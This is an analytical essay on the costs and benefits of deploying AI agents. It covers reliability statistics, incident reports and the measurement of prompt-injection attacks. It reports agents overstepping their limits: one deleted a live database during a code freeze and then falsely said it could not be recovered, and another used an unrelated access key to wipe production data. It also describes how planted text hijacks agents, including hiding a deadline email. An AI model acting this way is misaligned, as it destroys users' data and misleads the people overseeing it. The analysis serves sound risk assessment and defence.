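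Executives' survey answers about adoption are a poor substitute for such measurements, because a company can adopt an agent that loses money. The PYMNTS figure for large US companies and a survey that Wang and colleagues cite both measure adoption. In the latter, 35% of senior executives said their companies had adopted agents by 2023.

Users can also state what an agent is worth to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey of the company's researchers on what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and OpenAI's measurements are more modest. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's use of agents would have cost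 $2,400 a day at list prices. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay for 16 hours of human work, so a customer paying list prices would need a very large gain to break even.

### The value of information

An agent that gathers information can be valuable even if it saves no labour, because the information can lead to a better decision. Economists call the expected gain from better decisions the value of information. Suppose an importer is considering a new product that has a 60% chance of earning $50,000 and a 40% chance of losing $40,000. The expected profit is 0.6 × $50,000 − 0.4 × $40,000, or $14,000, so without further information the importer should go ahead.

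Now suppose an agent researches the market and gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the product would sell. An importer who follows the verdict has a 48% chance of importing a product that sells and an 8% chance of importing one that doesn't. The expected profit is 0.48 × $50,000 − 0.08 × $40,000, or $20,800. The research is therefore worth $6,800, before subtracting the agent's cost.

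If the verdict were right only 65% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because importing would still have a slightly positive expected profit after a negative verdict. The importer should go ahead whatever the agent reports. Bad information can also do harm if the user trusts it too much. An importer who obeyed a verdict no better than a coin flip would expect to make $7,000, half as much as with no research.

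Forecasting contests provide some evidence of how accurate such verdicts are. Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The choice of bot still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

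If bots are about as accurate as professionals, their main advantage is price. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. A team might be worth hiring for the importer's decision, but if all the sums were a tenth as large, the research would be worth only $680. Much of the benefit of forecasting agents may therefore come from small decisions that people now make without any research.

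The importer, however, needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the product goes on sale, and the contests mostly test other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think the best human forecasters are ahead. The Metaculus result is better evidence for forecasts of events outside the user's control, such as next year's shipping costs.

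### Benefits to others and the cost of delay

Some of an agent's benefits go to people other than its deployer. If the importer publishes the market research, other traders can use it too. The importer has no reason to count what they gain, but a government does.

A firm's own estimate can also be larger than the benefit to society. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which a firm that automates more than its rivals produces more and takes some of their customers. If every firm automates equally, each keeps the same share of total spending, so the expected gains in market share cancel out. Ten firms that each expect to win $1 million in sales from the others would together report $10 million in gains that would not occur. The paper does not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall. Cheaper or better services are still a real gain, and a government should count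 that gain but exclude the sales firms expect to take from each other.

Waiting to deploy an agent also means going without its benefits, and a cautious evaluation can miss this loss if it assumes that not having the agent does no harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The delay leads to crashes that the cars would have prevented, but these look like ordinary traffic accidents and nobody blames them on caution.

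The firm in the worked example expects a net benefit of $310,000 a year, so waiting six months costs it $155,000. Suppose a new safeguard available by then would halve its yearly losses of $240,000 from mistakes and attacks. If the firm could not add the safeguard to a running agent, it would recover the cost of waiting after about 16 months of use. If it could, it should start now and add the safeguard later. That conclusion could change once the evaluation includes rare disasters.

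### How quickly the benefits arrive

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon society benefits. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where agents have improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

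*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One reason is that pre-deployment tests can be misleading. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Consumers can adopt an agent quickly, as they did with Muse. There is also evidence from inside Anthropic, where METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the summary in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and observed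 no bottleneck that would stop it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these findings.

The finding is strong evidence that an organisation can change quickly, but an AI developer is close to the best case. Its staff understand the tools and can test much of their work by running it, and it needs no clinical trials. Chen and Stratton's 700 companies are more typical, but even they write software, which is easier to test than most office work. Kapoor and colleagues' view is therefore the safer assumption for an ordinary deployer. A firm whose reviewers are already busy should expect a new agent to lengthen their queue at first, and should include extra reviewers or automated tests in the agent's cost.

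## Losses from the agent's own mistakes

When an agent writes a faulty market report and an employee catches it, the firm loses the two hours it takes to write a new one. If the agent can also email the report to clients, pay invoices or edit a database, a mistake can cost far more than the work was worth, even without an attacker. The deployer has to estimate how often the agent makes such mistakes and how much damage they do.

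### How small error rates compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error does not change the chance of another, the probability of completing n steps correctly is

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

where e is the error rate per step. At 1%, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, about 60% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. The agent in the earlier worked example failed on only 2% of its tasks. If those tasks had 50 steps each, it could make only about one error in 2,500 steps.

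Real agents can often recover from errors. For example, they can try again when a program crashes or a payment page rejects an address. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, the error rate falls from e to e(1 − r). Repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate over 50 steps from 60% to 90%, and a 98% success rate would require repairing 96% of them. But an agent can only repair errors it notices, and copying a price from the wrong row of a table triggers no warning. It also can't take back an email it has already sent.

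An agent's errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of its 50-step tasks are routine, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and half are confusing, with a rate of 1.8%. The average error rate is 1%, but the agent completes about 90% of the routine tasks and 40% of the confusing ones, or 65% overall. If the deployer can recognise the confusing tasks in advance and give them to a person, the agent becomes much more useful than its average suggests. Clustering within a task is more harmful because one mistake can lead to others. For example, an agent that misreads a budget at step 3 may go on to order the wrong goods.

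The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about long tasks but a poor estimate for any particular agent. A deployer will learn more by measuring success on whole tasks of realistic length, because the results already reflect how errors cluster and whether the agent recovers from them.

### Success once and success every time

Testing each task once can still mislead, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency in 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged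 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Other models did far worse, including one that scored 18.6% for consistency although it could solve nearly every group of questions at least once in four tries.

How much checking an agent needs depends on whether its failures are limited to certain kinds of task or spread across all of them. A 97% success rate could mean that the agent always fails on three kinds of task out of 100, so the deployer can give those three to a person and check the rest lightly. It could also mean that the agent fails 3% of the time on every kind of task, so none is safe to leave unchecked. The deployer can distinguish the two only by running the same tasks repeatedly.

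The test probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The models also answer single questions without tools, so the test measures the model rather than a complete agent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Agents that operate websites from screenshots also depend on visual perception, so a deployer may get more reliable results by giving the agent text or structured data where possible.

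### Unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces

An agent can also finish its task but do something unwanted along the way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this in realistic versions of workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran them with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. This policy consists of written instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

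| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
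| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates for some kinds of outcome are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one using only the tasks where that outcome could occur.

Astra did much better than Sol, and unauthorised transactions were its most frequent problem without the policy. The policy reduced Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra's, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, so Astra's change could be chance. In 1,000 tasks, it would mean four fewer failures. The policy seemed to reduce Astra's unauthorised transactions, but not its data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go). A written rule about asking first may not help an agent that does not recognise a file as confidential.

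The zero results are also uncertain. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures in n tries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If 300 of OpenAI's tasks gave Astra a chance to delete something important, zero deletions would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, OpenAI would need about 30,000 tries without a failure.

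### From test results to an expected loss

Most office tasks are less likely to cause mistakes than OpenAI's, so a deployer has to multiply the 3.0% by the share of its own tasks that contain similar traps before using it as the failure rate in the expected-loss equation.

The firm in the worked example has 100,000 tasks a year, a 10% chance that a failure does harm, and an average harm of $1,000. If 5% of its tasks contain traps and Astra causes an unwanted outcome in 3.0% of those, the firm can expect 150 unwanted outcomes and $15,000 in losses a year. Applying the 3.0% to every task would give $300,000 in losses, almost as much as the example's net benefit of $310,000. The $15,000 is probably too low because it leaves out mistakes on ordinary tasks. The 10% also came from an example in which people reviewed the agent's work, whereas OpenAI counted actions the agent had already taken in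 the simulation. If half of the 150 outcomes did harm, the losses would be $75,000.

The firm can estimate the share of tasks with traps from its own records. If staff examined 400 randomly chosen past tasks and found traps in 20, the true share would probably be between 3% and 7%. The firm could then run the agent on copies of the same tasks, in a test system that sends no real payments or emails, to measure its own rate and use it in place of OpenAI's 3.0%. This would be worth doing even if the firm trusts OpenAI's numbers, because an agent's mistakes depend partly on how clearly the firm names its files and assigns permissions.

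Neither exercise gives the average harm. An unauthorised transaction could be a $12 subscription or a $50,000 order, and both count equally in OpenAI's percentages.

### Reach and reversibility

The harm from a mistake depends largely on how many people it affects and whether someone can undo it. Two well-known cases in which coding agents deleted live databases illustrate both factors.

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin posted the next day that it had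 worked, according to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes.

The lasting loss was therefore small, but it could have been larger if Lemkin had trusted the agent and rebuilt the records by hand. An agent can be wrong about the effects of its own mistake, so a deployer should ask the company that stores the data what can be recovered. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollbacks.

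The second deletion, in April 2026, affected many more people. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, described the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent made by the software company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and one command deleted both in nine seconds.

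The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane expected the billing problems alone to take weeks. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that the hosting company, Railway, had recovered the data by Monday. Abdelwahab says in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer got everything back. The remaining loss was mostly a weekend of disruption and emergency work, much of it at firms that had not chosen to use the agent.

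The same mistake by an agent can cause very different losses depending on recovery, as some invented figures show. Suppose the deletion affects 40 rental firms, and each loses $500 for every day without its records. Together they would lose $60,000 if recovery took three days, but only about $830 if PocketOS could undo the deletion in an hour. If nobody could recover the data and each firm had to spend $5,000 rebuilding its records, they would lose $200,000, not counting the days without records.

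Railway let users undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it in the web dashboard, but not if software sent the command directly, as the agent did. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to those commands. The change makes future mistakes less severe, but it doesn't make agents more accurate or cover every deletion. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same kind of rescue after someone or something deleted data inside its database. The reply was that PocketOS had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards cover, and that this was a very different situation.

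People make these mistakes too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer trying to fix a storage conflict deleted the wrong volume with the same command, apparently without an agent. The customer asked for help in the thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), and a Railway employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. An evaluation should count against agents only the losses they add to those people would cause without them. Agents may well add some, since they work faster than people and, in Abdelwahab's view, tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help.

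Backups don't help with some other mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, because the company can't make the stranger forget what they read. In OpenAI's tests with the confirmation policy, Astra deleted nothing important, and its most frequent unwanted outcome was data exfiltration. If real use follows the same pattern, newer agents may make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them will be impossible to undo. Mistaken payments are sometimes reversible, because a shop may accept a return or a bank may reverse a transfer.

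### What incident counts can show

Cases like these show that a type of failure is possible, and often which protection was missing. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many failures went unreported. Suppose a database lists ten cases in a year of agents deleting live data. If agents performed a million tasks with the necessary access and companies reported one deletion in 100, the rate was one per 1,000 tasks. If agents performed a billion such tasks and companies reported one deletion in ten, it was one per 10 million.

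Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret. If the number of incidents triples while the use of agents grows fivefold, the failure rate has fallen by 40%. Changes in how often incidents are reported can also distort the trend. Lemkin and Crane described their cases on social media and attracted wide attention, but a company that restores a backup may never tell anyone. An AI incident database also wouldn't normally include the customer who deleted the wrong volume without an agent, so it can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace.

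The entries can also misstate severity, because the first reports often appear before anyone knows what is recoverable. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, lists the Replit case as "Leading to Loss of Production Data", although the data was recovered. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which appeared about that long after the deletion and before Railway recovered the data. An analyst who averaged losses from such entries would count permanent losses that did not occur. Large losses that companies kept secret would bias the average downward.

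The companies involved also have an interest in who is blamed. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway conceded faults in its own product but blamed "your AI" in the title of its account. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published on the blog of a company that sells database tools, calls such cases failures of tools rather than agents. Each explanation is partly right, since the agent chose to delete the volume, the key let it, and the command had no undo. But the explanations point to different remedies, and a firm that accepts only one may pay for a better model when it needed a more limited key.

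Vendors also report results in flattering units. OpenAI states on its product page for Astra that the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol in one evaluation. A buyer can't calculate a loss from that number alone, since an 89% reduction could take the rate from 50% to 5.5% or from 1% to 0.11%.

A deployer's own logs are a better source of failure rates because they record successful tasks as well as mistakes. They are most useful if they include near misses, such as a deletion that a reviewer stopped in time. If reviewers stop 38 harmful deletions a year, and tests with planted errors show that they miss one in 20, then about two a year get through, and the firm can plan for these before they happen.

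## Losses from deliberate manipulation

Losses from attacks are harder to predict than losses from an agent's own mistakes, because attackers adapt. The firm in the worked example estimated that attacks would cost it $40,000 a year, based on invented figures for how often the agent meets an attack, how often an attack works and how much a successful attack costs. Testers have measured how often attacks work many times, but there is much less evidence on the other two figures.

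### How planted text redirects an agent

The model receives web pages in the same stream as the user's request, so it has to judge from wording and context which instructions to obey. It can't ignore everything on a page that looks like an instruction, because a user may want the agent to follow a shop's directions for returning a parcel. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, but the models still sometimes follow them.

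An attacker may want money, confidential files or access to a company's systems. In its report on tests of its model Opus 5, Anthropic considers attacks especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. One planted text can work on any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

The victim may not notice the manipulation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks its user's inbox for urgent messages. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

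### The loss from attacks

The expected loss from attacks is a product of three numbers:

Expected loss = exposure × attack success rate × loss per success

Exposure here means the number of times the agent reads planted text. Suppose the firm's agent reads 20 pages for each of its 100,000 tasks a year, and one page in 10,000 contains text meant to hijack it. Its exposure is then 200 a year. In one test that Anthropic reports, a single attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. If each successful attack costs $20,000, the firm would lose $124,000 a year with Sol and $8,000 with Opus 5.

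The least reliable figure here is the estimate that one page in 10,000 contains planted text, because the share depends on what the agent reads. An agent that reads strangers' emails all day will encounter far more planted text than one that visits 50 known suppliers. If the share were one page in 1,000, the firm would lose $80,000 a year even with Opus 5.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public set of measurements comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and was published by Dziemian and colleagues in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from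 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

These rates count every attempt, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. The higher figure may be a better estimate of the success rate for attackers who test their text privately and plant only what works.

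Even when attacks rarely succeed on a given attempt, they can also work in many different scenarios. Participants eventually hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

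Unlike most criminals, the participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a better attacker could exceed those rates. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios on an internal copy of the competition, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, now an old model.

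### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which it enlarged during 2026. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as Anthropic and OpenAI each reported for their own new models.

| Model | Earlier set (1,130 attacks) | Enlarged set (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
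| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

On the enlarged set, Opus 5's rate is 4.8%, so Astra's 8.5% is less than twice as high. A buyer who used the 2.0% first published for Opus 5 would think Astra more than four times as vulnerable. Even the newer comparison is imperfect because the safeguards differed, although OpenAI and Anthropic used nearly the same number of attacks (1,810 and 1,804). OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic left out its specific protections against planted text but kept general filters that pass some requests to an older model.

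The models' ranking can also change with the kind of work. On the earlier set, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, which had a rate of 5.9%. But when Anthropic tested both without safeguards in a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A firm whose agent works mainly in a browser should give more weight to the browser test.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers some newer models. It plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports success rates of 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5. The results are labelled k=5, presumably meaning five attempts per case. The leaderboard does not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find high rates,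 and it advertises the benchmark as the most successful at attacking leading models. GPT-6 Astra did better than Opus 5, the reverse of Gray Swan's result, but the margin of error is about four percentage points for each, so the difference could be chance. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5 is too large to be explained by chance.

### Why attempts are not independent

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and one result told the attacker nothing about the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

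P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For Sol, p is 3.1%, so at least one of 15 attempts should succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The table makes the same comparison for other models. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Anthropic.

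| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, enlarged set | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula overestimates every time because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose attacks never work in 78% of scenarios and work 14% of the time in the other 22%. The average success rate is still 3.1% per attempt. In the vulnerable scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 90% of the time, so the attacker succeeds in about 20% of all scenarios, which is what testers measured for Sol. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly into two groups.

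When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, all the successful attacks occurred in one of 14 scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average rate of 0.54%, but the rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%.

A deployer therefore needs to know whether its own tasks resemble the vulnerable scenarios. If they do, a determined attacker will probably succeed, and the average understates the danger. Otherwise, the average overstates it. The deployer can find out only by planting harmless test instructions in copies of its own tasks, many times for each kind of task.

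### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance only to those attacks, but real attackers can change their methods, which can greatly increase their success rate. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, also adapts, learning from its results on 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. Adding probes, which check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it, reduced that rate to 18.21%.

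Neither the 90.93% nor the 2.68% is a forecast for ordinary use. The 90.93% was measured after Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test, and few attackers can practise on an exact copy of a firm's tasks. The 2.68% depended heavily on the attacker.

The stronger attacker also exposed a weakness in how Anthropic's products combine models. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter blocks a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, although its filters block about 60% fewer of them. A firm that pays for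 the newest model may therefore rely on an older one for some of its work.

A larger collection of test attacks also does not always produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities used two automated tools to attack the same small model, collecting 7,132 successful attacks with one and 4,282 with the other. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, while the other failed in 11. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools repeating a few tricks in different words. With only 40 tasks, the exact gap means little, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons.

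Similarity between training and testing may also explain why OpenAI's two results for Astra differ so much. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was about threefold. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it internally, so Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. The two tests also count success differently, which could account for some of the gap, but the threefold figure is safer for planning.

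### How attackers choose

The amount of planted text that an agent meets depends on whether planting it pays. An attacker who only wants money will go ahead if

number of agents reached × success rate × gain per success > cost of the attack

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to prepare and earns $200 from each hijacked agent. At a 3.1% success rate, the attacker breaks even after about 800 agents have read the text, and at a 0.2% rate, after 12,500. Reaching 12,500 agents is hard when few people use them, but Meta's Muse had 10 million active users in November 2026, and 12,500 is about one in 800 of them. A safer model can therefore attract more attacks than a less safe one if it is much more popular.

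Larger permissions have the same effect. If the typical agent could spend $2,000 without approval instead of $200, an attacker with a 0.2% success rate would need to reach only 1,250 agents. One firm can protect itself by setting a lower limit, but this hardly changes the attacker's calculation, which depends on what most agents can do.

Attacks are probably cheap, and an attacker can spread the cost over many targets. Gray Swan's prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, although some participants may have cared more about the contest than the money. Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would work on the others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other competing models, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked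 on the strongest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do better to practise on the most resistant one available.

Attackers also face limits that tests leave out. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Someone who sends 200 strange emails to the same company will probably be noticed. The success rate for one attempt may be closer to the risk a single firm faces from text planted on the open web, while the rates for many attempts are more relevant to a firm that an attacker has deliberately targeted.

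Some attackers, however, are not motivated by money. A rival or saboteur may be willing to lose money to delete a firm's data, and the break-even calculation does not estimate how many such attackers there are.

### Rapid improvement and reasons for caution

Agents have quickly become better at resisting planted text. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With its strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal and noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

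Zero successes in 129 scenarios do not rule out successful attacks. Each scenario had ten attempts, so if attempts were independent, the rule of thumb of 3/n would put the true rate of successful attacks below about 0.23%. But successes cluster within scenarios, so it is safer to count scenarios, which means up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. In a later version of the test, Anthropic found one successful attack on Fable 5 with the same safeguards, after the filters had handed the task to Opus 4.8.

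Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases, but argues that preventing them in general is impossible. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim is about a different kind of attack, and that a model built to keep trusted and untrusted text apart might not have the weakness. This is a reasonable point about future systems, but it doesn't help a firm choosing among today's agents.

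Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a test in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although the flood of emails got the assistant's Google account suspended. Willison takes the failed attempts as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Results from another setting support that advice. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

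Caution can still be warranted when attacks succeed less often, because the expected loss also depends on how much each success costs. If 6,000 failed attempts show that the true success rate is below 0.05%, a firm that meets planted text 200 times a year should expect at most one success in ten years. At $20,000 per success, the expected loss is at most $2,000 a year, which is easily worth paying for a useful agent. If a success could destroy records worth $5 million, the expected loss could reach $500,000 a year, more than the $310,000 the agent in the worked example earns.

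### Misleading content without instructions

An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. The purchasing agent described earlier placed forty overpriced orders because it followed hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. A false report that the rival had gone bankrupt might have had the same effect. Sellers can plant fake reviews, invented test results or one-sided comparisons, and the agent may base its decision on them while doing what its user asked.

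Safeguards against planted instructions are poorly suited to false content such as fake reviews. Anthropic's probes detect text that resembles an instruction, which a fake review doesn't. According to Help Net Security, the university researchers' defence trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Buying the laptop with the best reviews passes that check even if the seller wrote all of them. Gray Swan's success rates don't measure this problem, since its scenarios test whether planted instructions can redirect an agent.

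The loss can be large compared with the value of the research. An importer in an earlier example gained $6,800 from an agent whose verdicts were right 80% of the time. In 32% of cases, the agent correctly warned against a product that would not sell. Suppose suppliers' false claims reverse half of those warnings. The importer now has a 24% chance of importing a bad product instead of 8%, and the expected profit is

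0.48 × $50,000 − 0.24 × $40,000 = $14,400

It was $14,000 without any research, so the agent's work is now worth $400. The agent's verdicts are still right 64% of the time, and nothing in its logs would look like an attack.

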